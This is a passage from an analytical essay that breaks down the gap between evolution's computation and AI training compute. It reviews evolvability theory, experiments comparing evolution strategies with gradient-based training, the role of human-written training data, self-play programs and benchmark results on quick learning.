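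GPT-3 received far more feedback per FLOP than evolution did. Each token of training text showed which of about 50,000 possible tokens came next, which is up to 16 bits, and took about 10^12 FLOP to process. For evolution, even the low total of 4 x 10^36 FLOP, which counts only one species at a time, comes to 10^28 FLOP per useful bit under Raj's middle estimate of 400 million useful bits. That is twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the evolution figure counts only useful bits, while the GPT-3 figure counts all the bits it received, of which it retained only a small part. GPT-3's feedback was also rich because it trained on text that people had written, which a gradient-free method could have used as well.

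### What selection can learn in feasible time

Selection may be unable to produce some things at any realistic speed. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed a theory of evolvability to find out which. According to Yampolskiy, Valiant treats evolution as a way of learning mathematical functions and asks which ones can evolve with given resources.

In Valiant's model, an organism is a rule that turns conditions into actions, and every set of conditions has an ideal action. An organism's fitness is how often it takes the ideal action under the conditions it meets. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and one that does noticeably better replaces its parent. A type of rule counts as evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point, and if the generations and mutants required grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This limit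 rules out exponential growth, such as work that doubles with each extra input.

Suppose an organism senses fifty signals, each on or off at random, and does best to act when three particular signals are all on. An organism that responds to two of them does better than one that responds to none, so selection can find the rule one signal at a time.

Now suppose the ideal is to act when an odd number of signals in some hidden group are on. An organism that has the right group except for one signal acts ideally half the time, no more often than by chance. There are about 10^15 possible groups, and every wrong one scores the same, so selection has no partial improvements to favor. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are not evolvable.

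Gradient descent usually fails on this problem too if the hidden group is large, because the gradient, averaged over many examples, is almost the same whichever group is right. Yet solving a set of linear equations identifies the group from about sixty random examples. Selection and gradient descent both fail because they need partly correct guesses to score better than wrong ones.

Valiant's theory sorts problems into feasible and infeasible, so it is too coarse to break down the raw gap between evolution's computation and AI training compute. Even if one method were a billion times slower than another on every problem, the theory would classify the same problems as feasible for both.

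### Where gradients lose their advantage

The penalty compares scores with gradients, so it assumes gradients exist. DNA comes in discrete letters, and an A can't change one per cent of the way to a G. Hannun notes that genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and recombination, are especially useful in large discrete spaces where gradients don't apply. Nobody knows how to write survival in a forest as a differentiable formula either. Engineers avoid both problems by using parameters that can vary smoothly and choosing tasks, such as predicting text, where the error responds smoothly to those parameters.

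A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. If every small change makes things worse, gradient descent stalls, even if a much better setting lies a little further away. This can't happen with the convex functions that the theorems assume, but nothing rules it out for neural networks or living things.

A toy formula from Raj shows how much computation such obstacles can add to selection. He assumes that each improvement requires the right values for R bits at once, that evolution tries all 2^R combinations, and that a capable learner needs C bits in total. Evolving the learner then takes ½ x 2^R x C/R times as much computation as the learning it can do in its lifetime. With C at 400 million and R at 1, the factor is 4 x 10^8, the same as a penalty of one test for every bit. With R at 30, as in Raj's own example, it is 7 x 10^15.

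The second figure shouldn't count in favour of gradient descent, even though it is large enough to cover the whole raw gap for Grok 4. If a change works only when thirty bits switch together, there is no gradient towards it, so gradient descent wouldn't have avoided the search. The formula can also produce almost any answer, because it depends heavily on R, which nobody has measured for real genomes.

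### How much of the gap this covers

The raw gap between evolution's computation and Grok 4's training compute is 14.3 orders of magnitude. A penalty of one factor of the dimension d would account for 8.9 of them if d is based on the full genome, leaving 5.4. It would leave between 6.3 and 6.9 if d is based on only the useful part of the genome, and more than ten if the effective dimension is 10,000. Theory doesn't set a minimum for the penalty, because it doesn't determine the effective dimension.

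These subtractions also assume that the two searches differ only in their feedback, but they differ in the number of tests and the computation per test, which together make up the raw gap between evolution and GPT-3. If a nematode lives for three days at 10^4 FLOP/s, it uses 2.6 x 10^9 FLOP, so Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP covers about 4 x 10^31 lives. GPT-3 trained on 3 x 10^11 tokens at about 10^12 FLOP each. Counting each life or token as one test, evolution ran about 10^20 times as many tests, each with about a four-hundredth of the computation.

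The dimension penalty applies to the number of tests, and a penalty of nine orders of magnitude leaves a factor of about 10^11 unexplained. No theorem about search rules can account for the rest, because it depends on how different a brain is from GPT-3 and on the number of worms the soil could feed, which has little to do with the number the search needed.

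## Experiments that run both methods on the same task

Experiments can measure the disadvantage of searching without gradients, at least on small problems, by training the same kind of network on the same task with an evolutionary method and a gradient-based one. The results range from a modest advantage for the evolutionary method to a disadvantage of about five orders of magnitude. Most of this variation comes from whether the task has an exact gradient and whether the network had already been trained.

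Most of these experiments use an evolution strategy, a gradient-free method that starts from one parameter setting and makes many variants of it by adding a small random number to each parameter. It scores the variants, averages their random changes with more weight on those that scored well, and moves the original setting by that average. If variants with a higher value of some parameter tend to score better, the move raises that parameter. When the random changes are tiny, the move follows the gradient plus a lot of noise, which would disappear completely only with an infinite population (the number of variants per step).

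A comparison can measure the data a run uses, the computation it performs or the time it takes. An evolution strategy skips the backward pass, so it needs about a third as much computation per example as a gradient method. Thousands of machines can also score variants at the same time while exchanging little more than the scores. An evolution strategy can therefore use more data and still finish sooner.

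### Games and simulated robots

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared an evolution strategy with gradient-based reinforcement learning. No formula connects the points a network wins in a video game to its parameters, so the exact gradient can't be calculated. The gradient-based methods instead vary the network's actions at random, then use backpropagation to make the actions that came before high scores more likely. Like the evolution strategy, they estimate the gradient from noisy scores.

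The robot tasks used small networks of a few thousand parameters, and the rival was a gradient method called TRPO. On the two harder tasks, hopping and walking, the evolution strategy needed seven and eight times as much simulated experience to match TRPO's final performance. On the other four it needed between 0.3 and 1.2 times as much. (The networks were the same, but on some tasks the evolution strategy chose from ten levels of force instead of a continuous range, which helped it explore.)

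On 51 Atari video games, the evolution strategy trained on a billion frames per game, and the gradient method A3C trained on 320 million. Both used about the same amount of computation, and the evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. The evolution strategy finished in an hour on 720 processors, while A3C took a day. Using more processors also cut the time needed to train a humanoid robot to walk, from 11 hours on 18 processor cores to 10 minutes on 1,440. The total computation rose from about 200 core-hours to 240.

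Salimans and colleagues attributed the close result to where each method adds randomness. A gradient method that varies every action accumulates more noise in longer games, while an evolution strategy varies the parameters once and plays the whole game with them.

An evolution strategy resembles natural selection only loosely, because it averages a whole generation into one parent. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a closer analogue, a genetic algorithm. In each generation it kept the best of about a thousand networks and filled the next generation with mutated copies of them. The networks had more than four million parameters, and the algorithm played 13 Atari games roughly as well as the evolution strategy and two gradient methods, A3C and DQN. It used five times as many frames as DQN but a fifth of the computation, and it took about four hours on one desktop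 computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. The scores for the other methods came from earlier papers, and the DQN was the original version, without later improvements.

Some of these games turned out to be unexpectedly easy. Random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best, beat DQN on three of the 13. In Frostbite, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, random search found a network that scored 3,620 in under an hour, against DQN's 797. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm beat DQN's final score in its first generation, before it had selected anything. If good networks are that common, a comparison of search methods mostly measures how well each one avoids getting stuck. On the simulated humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and ended up slightly worse.

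### Digit recognition

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Zhang, Clune and Stanley trained a network of 3.3 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for this task, so they could compare the evolution strategy's estimate with it at every step.

The evolution strategy's estimate had a 3.9% correlation with the true gradient when it used 10,000 variants per step, the number in the code that Salimans and colleagues released. A random direction in 3.3 million dimensions would typically have a correlation of about 0.06%. After 2,000 steps, the evolution strategy recognised 97.0% of the test digits and gradient descent recognised 98.7%. Gradient descent also relies on rough estimates, since gradients from two random batches of images had a correlation of only 39%.

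To find out how many variants would close the gap, Zhang and colleagues used a substitute. They took the true gradient and added enough noise to bring the correlation down to a chosen level. At the 3.9% level, the substitute's learning curve was almost identical to the real evolution strategy's. At 20%, it came within about a tenth of a percentage point of gradient descent after 40,000 steps, and a real evolution strategy needed about 274,000 variants per step to reach a correlation of 20%. (Having 27 times as many variants raised the correlation about fivefold, as one would expect if random errors were averaging out.)

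The evolution strategy would therefore have to run the network 274,000 times per step, while gradient descent needs the equivalent of three runs. Each step of the evolution strategy would take about 90,000 times as much computation.

The same results give a second estimate. At 4% correlation, the substitute reached 98.4% after 40,000 steps, less than gradient descent reached after 2,000. With 10,000 variants per step, an evolution strategy would need at least 67,000 times the computation for a slightly worse result. Both estimates assume the substitute behaves like an evolution strategy over runs much longer than the one used to test it. Zhang and colleagues also warned that digit recognition may not be representative of other problems.

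### Fine-tuning language models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it for particular tasks. A penalty proportional to the number of parameters would make gradient-free fine-tuning hopeless for a model with billions of them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a method that in effect has a population of two. At each step it picks one random change to all the parameters, tests the model with that change added and then subtracted, and moves the parameters in whichever direction did better. On a model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps instead of 625, or 32 times as many, which would be about 21 times the computation with batches of equal size. On a model with 350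 million parameters, it took 100 times as many steps as fine-tuning and came within five percentage points of it.

MeZO's advantage is that it needs less memory. Backpropagation used up to twelve times as much in this implementation. For a model with 30 billion parameters, MeZO used half as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) as ordinary fine-tuning, probably because MeZO could fit the model on one chip while backpropagation had to spread it over several. This ratio therefore compares hardware use and gives little information about how much arithmetic each search needed.

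*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to reasoning tasks, where the model gets a score only for its finished answer. Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle that involves making a target number from a few given ones (for instance, 24 from 3, 5 and 9). They compared an evolution strategy with a population of 30 against PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. They scored the same total number of attempts in every run.

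The evolution strategy outperformed its rivals on all seven models. It raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 31% to 67%, while the better of its rivals reached 55%. It raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from almost nothing to 14%, while its rivals stayed below 1%. In most cases it matched its rivals with less than a fifth of the attempts. This data efficiency is surprising, and the paper's revised abstract no longer lists it among the method's advantages. All these figures come from a single kind of puzzle.

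*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that allows far larger populations. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. Giving each variant its own random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 table takes nearly 17 million random numbers, and moving them around the chip takes longer than the arithmetic. EGGROLL instead draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each entry by the product of its row's number and its column's number. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Although each variant's change is very restricted in form, the average over a large population is not.

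Sarkar and colleagues gave EGGROLL and GRPO the same hardware and the same time on Countdown, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. But EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, and GRPO only 64. If each update used one full set of answers, EGGROLL produced about eleven times as many in total as GRPO. So EGGROLL did better in equal time but used much more data, whereas Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy did better with equal data. The model also suited EGGROLL because its design needs little memory for each answer. On Transformers, the usual design for language models, the two methods performed about equally.

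Equal scores on one task don't guarantee equal capability, since fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, claims in its title that evolution strategies cause such damage. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found the opposite when they trained a model to give shorter answers. At about the same reward, GRPO changed the model's behaviour roughly twice as much as the evolution strategy did. If an evolution strategy does more damage to the model's other abilities, single-task comparisons overrate it.

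### Why thirty variants can be enough

A population of 30 gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that the sampling error grows with the number of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an estimate from a single random direction has a squared error about 17 million times the squared length of the gradient. With 30 directions averaged, the ratio is still more than half a million.

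The noise does little harm if the effective dimension is small, and adding parameters doesn't always increase the effective dimension. Suppose a formula predicts the price of a house from its floor area, and someone enters the floor area twice, with a separate parameter for each copy. Only the sum of the two parameters affects the prediction, so the search is no harder than it was with one parameter. Salimans and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue that a bigger network isn't necessarily harder for an evolution strategy to train.

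Pretrained language models seem to have many such idle directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a small pretrained language model needed only 0.43 to 0.62% of its 413,000 adjustable dimensions to learn a task, or about 1,800 to 2,600, while small networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32% of theirs. The paper tested only one language model on one task, and it warns against generalising to large models.

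Good settings may also be common near the starting point. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes networks that do well at particular tasks as densely packed around the pretrained weights. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a prompt, which made it resemble the text prediction the model had already been trained on. In their theory, the number of steps depends on the number of directions in which the error curves appreciably, not on the number of parameters.

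Gradient descent had already done the compute-intensive part of the search during pretraining, so the small ratios for fine-tuning measure only its short final stage.

### Pretraining from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small language model without gradients. It had six layers of width 256 and learned to predict text one character at a time. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 sequences of text per step, and the small populations did much worse. With the largest population, the model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per character (lower is better), while a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data reached 3.58.

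The largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the Transformer. The two networks had different designs, so this ratio doesn't cleanly measure search efficiency. The evolved network used 8-bit integers, while the Transformer used 32-bit floating-point numbers and was trained by gradient descent without the usual refinements. With the same number of GPU-hours, the Transformer could also have trained on more text, which might well have put it ahead.

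The evolution strategy probably did much more than 180 times as much arithmetic as the Transformer. Each variant has to process at least one sequence, so the evolution strategy processed at least a million sequences per step. The Transformer processed 16, and the backward pass tripled the computation for each. That makes a ratio of more than 20,000, assuming that the two networks need similar amounts of arithmetic per character. Sixteen sequences probably left most of the GPU idle, while a million variants kept it busy, which would explain why the ratio of GPU-hours was so much smaller.

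*EA4LLM* (2025) also proposes pretraining language models with an evolution strategy, scoring each variant by the probability it gives to the correct text. Nobody appears to have done this at anything near the scale of a leading model. If training without gradients multiplied the compute required by as much as it did for digit recognition, repeating Grok 4's training this way would take about 5 x 10^31 FLOP, or more than two thousand years at the largest known AI data centre.

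### The measured ratios and the raw gap

Each ratio in the table is the resources used by the evolutionary method divided by those used by the gradient method, so a number above 1 means that evolution needed more. The two methods performed about equally well in most rows, but the evolutionary method performed better in the last two.

| Experiment | Parameters | Population | Data | Computation | Time |
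|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Salimans and colleagues | not given | 10,000 in released code | 3 | about 1 | 1/24 |
| Atari against DQN, Such and colleagues | over 4 million | 1,000 | 5 | 1/5 | about 1/50 |
| Digit recognition, Zhang and colleagues | 3.3 million | 274,000 | 1 | 90,000 (predicted) | not given |
| MeZO, Malladi and colleagues | 13 billion | 2 | 32, with equal batches | 21, with equal batches | 1/2 in GPU-hours (30-billion model) |
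| Countdown, Qiu and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | 30 | under 1/5 in most cases | probably under 1/5 | not given |
| Countdown, Sarkar and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1,024 | about 11 | not given | 1 |
| Pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues | not given | 1 million | 1 | probably over 20,000 | 180 in GPU-hours |

The two large compute ratios, about four and five orders of magnitude, both come from training from scratch on a task with an exact gradient, as in Grok 4's pretraining. Five orders of magnitude would explain about a third of the raw gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude between evolution's computation and Grok 4's training compute.

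The penalty would probably be larger for a larger search. In the digit experiment, it was about one thirty-sixth of the number of parameters. If that proportion held for the 7.5 x 10^8 bytes of the full genome, the penalty would be about 2 x 10^7, or a little over seven orders of magnitude, which would explain half of the raw gap. This estimate extrapolates from one small network, although Kaya and Hashemi's error formula gives some reason to expect the penalty to grow with the number of parameters.

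In the Atari and robot experiments, however, gradient methods had to learn only from outcomes, as natural selection did, and their advantage ranged from nothing to about a factor of ten. So a good part of their advantage in pretraining may come from the engineers' choice of task. Backpropagation would have saved much less compute if the engineers had trained their models by survival instead of on text. But these experiments used small networks and short games, and gradient methods might pull further ahead on harder tasks that nobody has tried with both methods.

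### How laboratory evolution differs from natural selection

Laboratory evolution has several advantages that natural selection lacked. It uses network designs that people developed for gradient descent, and some need further adjustment before evolution works on them. Salimans and colleagues found their method brittle until they changed how the networks processed their inputs. Experimenters also choose the size of the mutations, and they can retest a promising candidate, whereas an animal lives only once. Such and colleagues had each generation's ten best networks play 30 extra games each to check that their scores weren't luck.

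An evolution strategy also uses information from variants that score badly. It moves the parameters away from them, so every variant in the population contributes to the next step. In nature, an animal that dies young affects the next generation only by leaving no offspring. The humanoid robot task gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The genetic algorithm, which also discards low scorers, took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy. If that ratio held more widely, it would add about one order of magnitude to natural selection's penalty.

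Natural selection had advantages that these experiments lacked. Animals recombine their genes, but Such and colleagues left recombination out for simplicity. Selection also searched a compact genome, whereas these experiments search directly for the finished weights. Such and colleagues cite earlier work in which indirect codes greatly improved evolved robot gaits, and they expected the same idea to help with their humanoid. Natural selection could also change the body and the wiring of the brain, which these experiments did not do. Other researchers do evolve network architectures, learning rules or self-copying programs known as digital organisms, but those experiments don't also train the same network with a gradient method.

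The experiments also differ from natural evolution in scale. The genetic algorithm's Atari runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations, and the largest population in any of these experiments was about a million. Life on Earth has had about 10^12 generations, and an average nematode species may have up to 4 x 10^16 members. An evolution strategy gains little from a population that large once its estimate of the gradient is good enough. No experiment has come close to testing whether natural selection gains more, but it might, because a large population can keep many different designs alive at once, including some that only become useful much later.

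## Different goals and different starting points

The lack of gradients accounts for about five of the 14.3 orders of magnitude in the raw gap between evolution's computation and Grok 4's training compute, based on the digit-recognition experiment, and perhaps nine in theory. Much of the rest may have little to do with search efficiency, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence in particular and AI models don't start from nothing.

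### What natural selection spent its computation on

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving young, and a better brain is only one way to do that. A worm that resists a parasite may outbreed a worm that learns faster. Shulman and Bostrom and Cotra describe several ways in which natural selection is wasteful as a search for intelligence:

- Much of it acts on bodies and immune systems.
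- Population sizes depend on food and space. Cotra thought it likely that they were far too large for an efficient search.
- Survival is a noisy test of a brain.
- The same lethal mutations keep appearing, and selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- Where intelligence pays badly, improvements to it spread slowly, which delays any later improvements that build on them.
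- A species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely.

A rough example shows how much noise could matter. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's average number of surviving young from 1 to 1.01, while luck makes the number vary with a standard deviation of 1. Someone comparing animals with and without the mutation would need about 80,000 of each for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Each tenfold cut in the standard deviation reduces the number needed a hundredfold, so with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 800 of each would be enough.

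The computation wasted on repetition is harder to estimate. In a nematode species with 4 x 10^16 members, a given letter of the genome changes in some 400 million newborn worms every generation, if worms copy DNA about as accurately as mammals do. If the change is lethal, hundreds of millions of worms repeat the same failed test. But a worm that dies before its nervous system forms adds almost nothing to Cotra's total, so these early deaths waste fewer FLOP than their number suggests.

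Large populations are also useful. In a species of that size, about four newborn worms per generation have new errors at both DNA letters of any chosen pair. If neither change helps without the other, the two might take a very long time to appear together in a small population.

The savings also overlap. When a parasite kills a quick learner, selection acts on immunity, and the death adds noise to the test of learning. Leaving parasites out of a simulation would solve both problems, so multiplying the two savings would count the same saving twice.

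Shulman and Bostrom had no basis for choosing between a total reduction of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These reductions would lower Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last figure is hard to believe, since the K computer could perform that many operations in one second. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would lower the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, 3 x 10^51 FLOP, to 3 x 10^26 FLOP, a little less than Grok 4's training compute.

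An engineer could avoid most of this waste while still using mutation and selection, so the savings reflect the advantage of designed search over natural selection rather than the advantage of gradients. If the savings came to ten orders of magnitude, a well-run evolutionary algorithm would need 10^31 FLOP, only 4.3 orders more than Grok 4. That difference is slightly smaller than the penalty for lacking gradients in the digit experiment. Because the ten is a guess, the match isn't evidence, but gradients could be responsible for less than a third of the raw gap.

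Like evolution, AI training doesn't aim directly at intelligence. A language model spends much of its training learning to predict names, spelling and legal boilerplate, and abilities such as reasoning emerge partly because they help with prediction. Still, predicting what people write is much closer to the skills developers want than an organism's survival in soil is.

### What people gave the models

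A language model's training text comes from people with evolved brains and years of education. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that this data is like "the whole world as projected by people onto text". The text includes worked sums, working programs and explanations of why other programs fail. A model that learns to predict it learns from the results of thinking people have already done.

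*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forum post about Cotra's report, argues that human knowledge lets machine learning systems "skip" large parts of evolution. The post gives the evolution anchor a weight of 3% instead of Cotra's 10%, partly for this reason and partly because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms.

Writing is a late product of cultural evolution, only about five thousand years old. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) contrasts speech, which children acquire without lessons, with writing, which every child has to be taught. A language model learns from writing, so its training doesn't repeat the long process that produced the human capacity for language.

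One way to estimate the inheritance is to count the computation that people's brains performed while writing the model's training text. Many current models train on 10^12 to 10^13 words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). If people typed these at one word per second, with brains performing 10^15 FLOP/s, the writing took 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, or two to twenty times Grok 4's training compute. Adding this to Grok 4's training compute would lower the raw gap from 14.3 to between 13 and 13.8 orders of magnitude.

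That estimate is too low, because authors also think before they type and draw on what others have discovered. A much more generous estimate would include all the computation that seven billion brains do in a century, about 2 x 10^34 FLOP. Evolution's total would still be almost seven orders of magnitude larger. Adding the computation that evolved those brains to the model's total would close the gap, but it would do so for any training method, good or bad, so this version of the objection makes it impossible to compare search methods.

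Human text saves the developer the extra compute that gradient descent would need to reach Grok 4's abilities without any such text. This saving is different from the work that went into writing the text, and no one has tried to reach those abilities without it. Gradient-free methods can also use human text, so the text, like the waste in natural selection, could explain part of the raw gap without being an advantage of gradients.

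People also designed the networks and the training method, whereas natural selection had to find neurons, synapses that change with experience, and the wiring for each sense. The thinking behind AI designs took little computation by comparison. Ten thousand researchers thinking around the clock for ten years would add about 3 x 10^27 FLOP. But an idea such as backpropagation can save far more computation than it took to think of, so counting its inventors' brain activity would not measure its value.

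### Self-play without human games

Game-playing programs offer a partial test of how much human data matters. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random parameters and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore promising continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network does alone. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. Every move therefore provides feedback. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the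 tests get gradually harder, as Shulman and Bostrom recommended.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

The raw gap between evolution's computation and a model's training compute can be very large even when the model learns without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero builds on, used no human games, yet its raw gap is as large as GPT-3's, and GPT-3 learned from human text.

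AlphaZero did inherit other things from people. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, so it could look ahead knowing exactly what each move would do. They also chose the search method, network design and board encoding. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of moves and played about as well, so perfect knowledge of the rules was probably not essential. But a game also has a definite result, which takes almost no computation to determine. Many of the things language models do, such as explaining an idea clearly, have no comparably simple test of success.

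The more serious limitation is that self-play, while removing the difference in data, makes the difference in capability much bigger. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained for shogi can't play Go well. Evolution never produced a brain that only plays Go, so there is no total for evolution's computation to compare with AlphaZero's training compute.

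Cotra had used another game program, AlphaStar, as evidence against the evolution anchor. AlphaStar's training used less compute than a second of evolution. She reasoned that if engineers' methods were no better than natural selection, this training should have produced something about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Instead, AlphaStar played StarCraft II at the level of top players. However, it had started by imitating human games, and it didn't need other abilities that a jellyfish needs, such as finding food. Her argument is good evidence that learning one chosen skill can take very little compute, but weaker evidence about how much compute a whole animal's abilities would take.

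### Learning from few examples

Learning something new from a little experience has long been a standard example of something brains do that models don't. In 2020, Cotra wrote that no model could learn a complex new skill, such as an unfamiliar game, from a few minutes of experience. She thought that transformative AI might need to learn this efficiently, and the evolution anchor assumes that training a model to do so would take about as much computation as evolving the ability did.

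Models can now do this, at least in some games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did so partly by using a compact shorthand to write down the rules it inferred.

Astra's score depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) emphasises this difference and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The higher score still seems fairer to compare with human scores, because human testers keep their memories between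 moves.

Only weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting the model keep its reasoning roughly tripled its scores. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol then solved all six levels. By then it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. It would be hard to place such a model on a scale from worms to people.

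According to the newspaper count, Astra's training took fourteen orders of magnitude less computation than evolution. So at least one form of quick learning takes far less computation than the evolution anchor's estimate. But Astra learns new games quickly only after training on an enormous amount of data, much of it written by people who were already quick learners.

Models still need far more data than children to learn a language in the first place. Children hear roughly 10^7 to 10^8 words during early development, and many current models train on at least ten thousand times as many. *Baby Scale* (2026) suggests that the causes include the models' design, training methods and kind of data. According to *Reading Without a Reader*, such comparisons are accurate only to an order of magnitude, since children also see, touch and talk with people.

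In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) found from parents' reports on 1,841 children that the odds of a child saying a given word grow with roughly the eleventh to thirteenth power of age. A child of 22 months has nearly three times the odds of a child of 20 months. If each month of listening counted equally, the odds would be only a tenth higher. Older children evidently get more out of each word they hear. Small language models that Frank trained on speech addressed to children showed no such acceleration.

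The finding has limits. Parents reported the words children said, so some of the acceleration may reflect better control of the mouth and tongue. The models also used the 2019 GPT-2 design, but much larger models do learn new words from a single prompt.

The children's advantage might come from a head start that evolution gave them. Cotra mentions that babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects, physics and the structure of language. But experiments with small models suggest that a built-in grammar is less necessary than many linguists thought. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), models without a built-in grammar learned something about several difficult rules of syntax from about ten million words, even when the text contained no direct examples.

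They didn't learn all of it, however. On rules about which noun a word like "himself" can refer to, the models levelled off at about 75% even with a hundred million words, while children reach 90% by the age of six. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on a hundred million words or fewer don't consistently match people on any test of syntax. Evolution's computation may account for some of this difference, but a developer with trillions of words available may not need to repeat it.

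### Judgement and control of a body

In the same late 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He gave no measurements, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games came later, so the difference may already be smaller than he described.

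Sutskever also suggested that evolution may have given people a value function, a sense of whether things are going well before the outcome is known, and that emotions might be part of it. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. AlphaZero's estimate of the final result is also a value function, which it learned by gradient descent within hours. It is much less clear whether training can produce an equally good one for ordinary life, which has no clear win or loss, though Sutskever thought it might.

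The training runs in the raw gap were for games and language, not for controlling a body, so their totals leave out the computation needed to add an animal's range of movement. That could be far less than evolution used. Cotra listed motor control among the skills where models had already made substantial progress with vastly less computation than evolution. Engineers also build a robot's motors and sensors, while a genome has to provide for growing, feeding, repairing and copying the body. AI developers don't need a search to do most of that work.

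### Sorting the sources of the gap

The table lists differences between evolution and AI training, but not the uncertainty about how many FLOP a neuron performs. It groups the differences by search rule (how each process uses feedback), target (what it rewarded), starting point (what it inherited) and product (what it produced). Only the first row depends on having gradients. Several rows overlap, so their sizes don't add up to the raw gap.

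| Source of the gap | What it reflects | Rough size in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Training has a slope for every parameter, while a life yields one score | Search rule | About 5 in the digit experiment; 4 to 9 in theory, depending on the effective dimension |
| Selection discards low scorers instead of learning from them | Search rule | About 1, from one robot task |
| The same harmful mutations keep recurring | Search rule | Unknown |
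| Selection also acts on bodies and immunity | Target | Unknown |
| Survival is a noisy test of intelligence | Target | 2 for each tenfold cut in noise |
| Food and space set population sizes | Target | More than 4, if one species at a time is enough |
| Language models learn from human text | Starting point | 0.5 to 1.3 if the time spent typing counts as training; the true saving is unknown |
| People supply network designs, rules and scoring | Starting point | Unknown |
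| Each AlphaZero network plays only one game | Product | Unknown |
| Children learn language from far fewer words | Product | 4 to 6 in words; unknown in FLOP |
| Animals grow, move and maintain a body | Product | Unknown |

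## Comparing training with one human lifetime

Grok 4's training used about five hundred times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, but two hundred trillion times less than evolution. The relevant ratio depends on whether training a model is more like educating a brain or evolving one.

### The genome as code

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argues that it is more like educating one. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as general as a person's), he matches parts of human development with parts of a project to build a program that plays Pac-Man:

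| Human | Program |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code people write to build and train the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
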